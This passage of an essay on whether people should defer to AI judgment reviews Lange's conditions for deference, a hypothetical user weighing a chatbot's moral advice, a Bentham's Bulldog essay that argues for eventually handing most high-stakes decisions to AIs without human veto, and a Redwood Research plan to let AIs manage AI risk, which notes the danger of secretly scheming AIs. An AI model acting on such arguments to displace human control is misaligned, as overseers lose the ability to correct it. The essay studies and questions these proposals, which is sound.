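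Lange rejects this view. People can't easily see how such a system reached its conclusion, and its successes may make it look infallible. Someone who has set aside her own reasons is also badly placed to notice its mistakes. On his alternative, a total-evidence view, the output is one reason among others. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four cases:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
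2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
4. The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise she should defer, so the view is closer to complete deference than its name suggests. Lange proposes that a user in the fourth case could prompt the system again with the missing reasons, which is one way to apply Elga's amended rule. Lange thinks few current systems qualify, although some narrow tools for medical imaging come close.

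His examples come from fields such as medicine and finance, where results eventually show who was right. The four conditions make sense for values too, but under them Nora should nearly always hold back from deferring to the chatbot. Nobody has validated it on questions about what is better, its verdicts depend on who tells the story, which looks like a recurring error, and comparable systems disagree on contested questions. Nora also knows things about her brother that she didn't tell the chatbot.

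She can still treat the output as evidence, as she did with the less skilled forecaster, but she would need some idea of the chatbot's error rates. If she suspects that it favours family over leisure whatever the circumstances, its answer should hardly change her view.

The chatbot's reasons may be more useful to Nora than its number, because she can assess them herself. With help from another AI model, Zhu and Lazar counted the points raised in 100 of the MoReBench cases and found more than twice as many that appeared only in a model's checklist as only in the philosopher's. If the chatbot mentions that her brother has just lost his job, or that she has cancelled on him twice, Nora can see for herself that this matters, and the chatbot's reliability as a judge becomes less important.

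### Handing moral decisions to AI

In a guest post on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should go much further than asking AIs for advice and eventually let them make most high-stakes decisions. On this view, AIs could be more virtuous than people, because developers can build them with moral aims, whereas evolution had no such aims in shaping people. AIs could also be far more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

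The essay recommends AIs that reflect on moral arguments and change their values in response, and opposes locking in the values people have now. Any past society that had locked in its values would have preserved terrible errors, and ours is probably making some too, perhaps about wild animals or future digital minds. If there are moral facts, reflective AIs should pursue them. If there are none, they should act on a compromise between the views people would hold after ideal reflection, weighted by how many people would hold each. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run on such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future not guided by moral values would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

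Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping people in charge with AIs as their advisers, comparing it to giving an amateur a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. He adds that people would ignore the advice they most needed, since the errors that persist are the ones they least want to correct. Some object that putting AIs in charge would disenfranchise people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds may be digital, and that human rule might exclude those minds far more seriously. He also suggests that people could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what happens further away.

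Another worry is that someone may care about particular things, such as the environment, without caring about whatever turns out to be good. Bentham's Bulldog answers that if your idealized self would care about something, you have reason to care about it now. This is close to Smith's claim about coherence and has the same problem, because your idealized self is an expert for you only if its new concerns come from knowing more.

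The essay sets strict conditions for the handover. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing their own aims. The AIs should also have stable preferences, be willing to revise their values, and have done well at lower-stakes decisions such as running a company. To prevent a power grab, governments might act only on plans that the leading companies' models all endorse. An early handover should be reversible by some legal process.

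Bentham's Bulldog also acknowledges that ethics is harder to verify than other subjects, and promises a fuller answer in a later piece. The essay's interim suggestions are benchmarks for philosophy and surveys asking philosophers whether AIs are better at it than the best humans. Once people are convinced that AIs are better, they can ask them whether their conclusions are objectively true or just views the AIs happen to endorse.

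The comparison with Carlsen assumes that people can tell who is better, as they can in chess because games have winners. Philosophers could recognise a good argument that they would not have thought of, much as a mathematician can check a proof she could not have found, so their opinion would be worth having. But the essay's case for a handover depends on AIs answering questions that philosophers have never settled, such as whether creating extra lives that are barely happy makes the world better. If most philosophers reject an AI's answer, a survey can't show whether the AI has surpassed them or gone wrong. Running a company well wouldn't settle this either, since it mainly tests competence.

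*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses a narrower handover. The aim is for AIs to take over nearly all the work of managing the risks from AI, including making strategic decisions and building safer successors. People would keep control of longer-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. Some group of humans would still be able to correct the AIs.

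Redwood hopes the first AIs given this trust would use it to make later ones more trustworthy, so the first ones would not have to be perfect. It would start with AIs about as capable as top human experts, because people can oversee these more easily than stronger ones. Given a good start, the post estimates a better than 90% chance that the AIs would manage the risks with about a month's lead over rival projects. It also says that deferring in a hurry would pose huge risks and that more time would be much better. Its argument mostly sets aside the danger of AIs that secretly scheme against their developers.

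Under this plan, people would defer to AIs about facts and strategy while supplying the values themselves, as the delegation theorem also assumes. The plan requires less trust than Bentham's Bulldog asks for, but the missing track record is still a problem. Redwood wants AIs with good judgement in areas where feedback is poor and nobody can check the work effectively, and evidence of that judgement would have to come from easier tasks that people can check.

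Strategy is also hard to separate from values. Redwood notes that it may sometimes reduce overall risk to build a system too capable for anyone to be confident of its alignment, if that is the only way to hold off a rival. Whether to do this depends partly on how bad each kind of failure would be, and people may disagree about that. The AIs could ask them, but Redwood expects that asking will eventually be too slow. The AIs would then have to predict how people would weigh the two failures. People could test those predictions in advance by having the AIs forecast a group's answers to similar questions and then asking the group.
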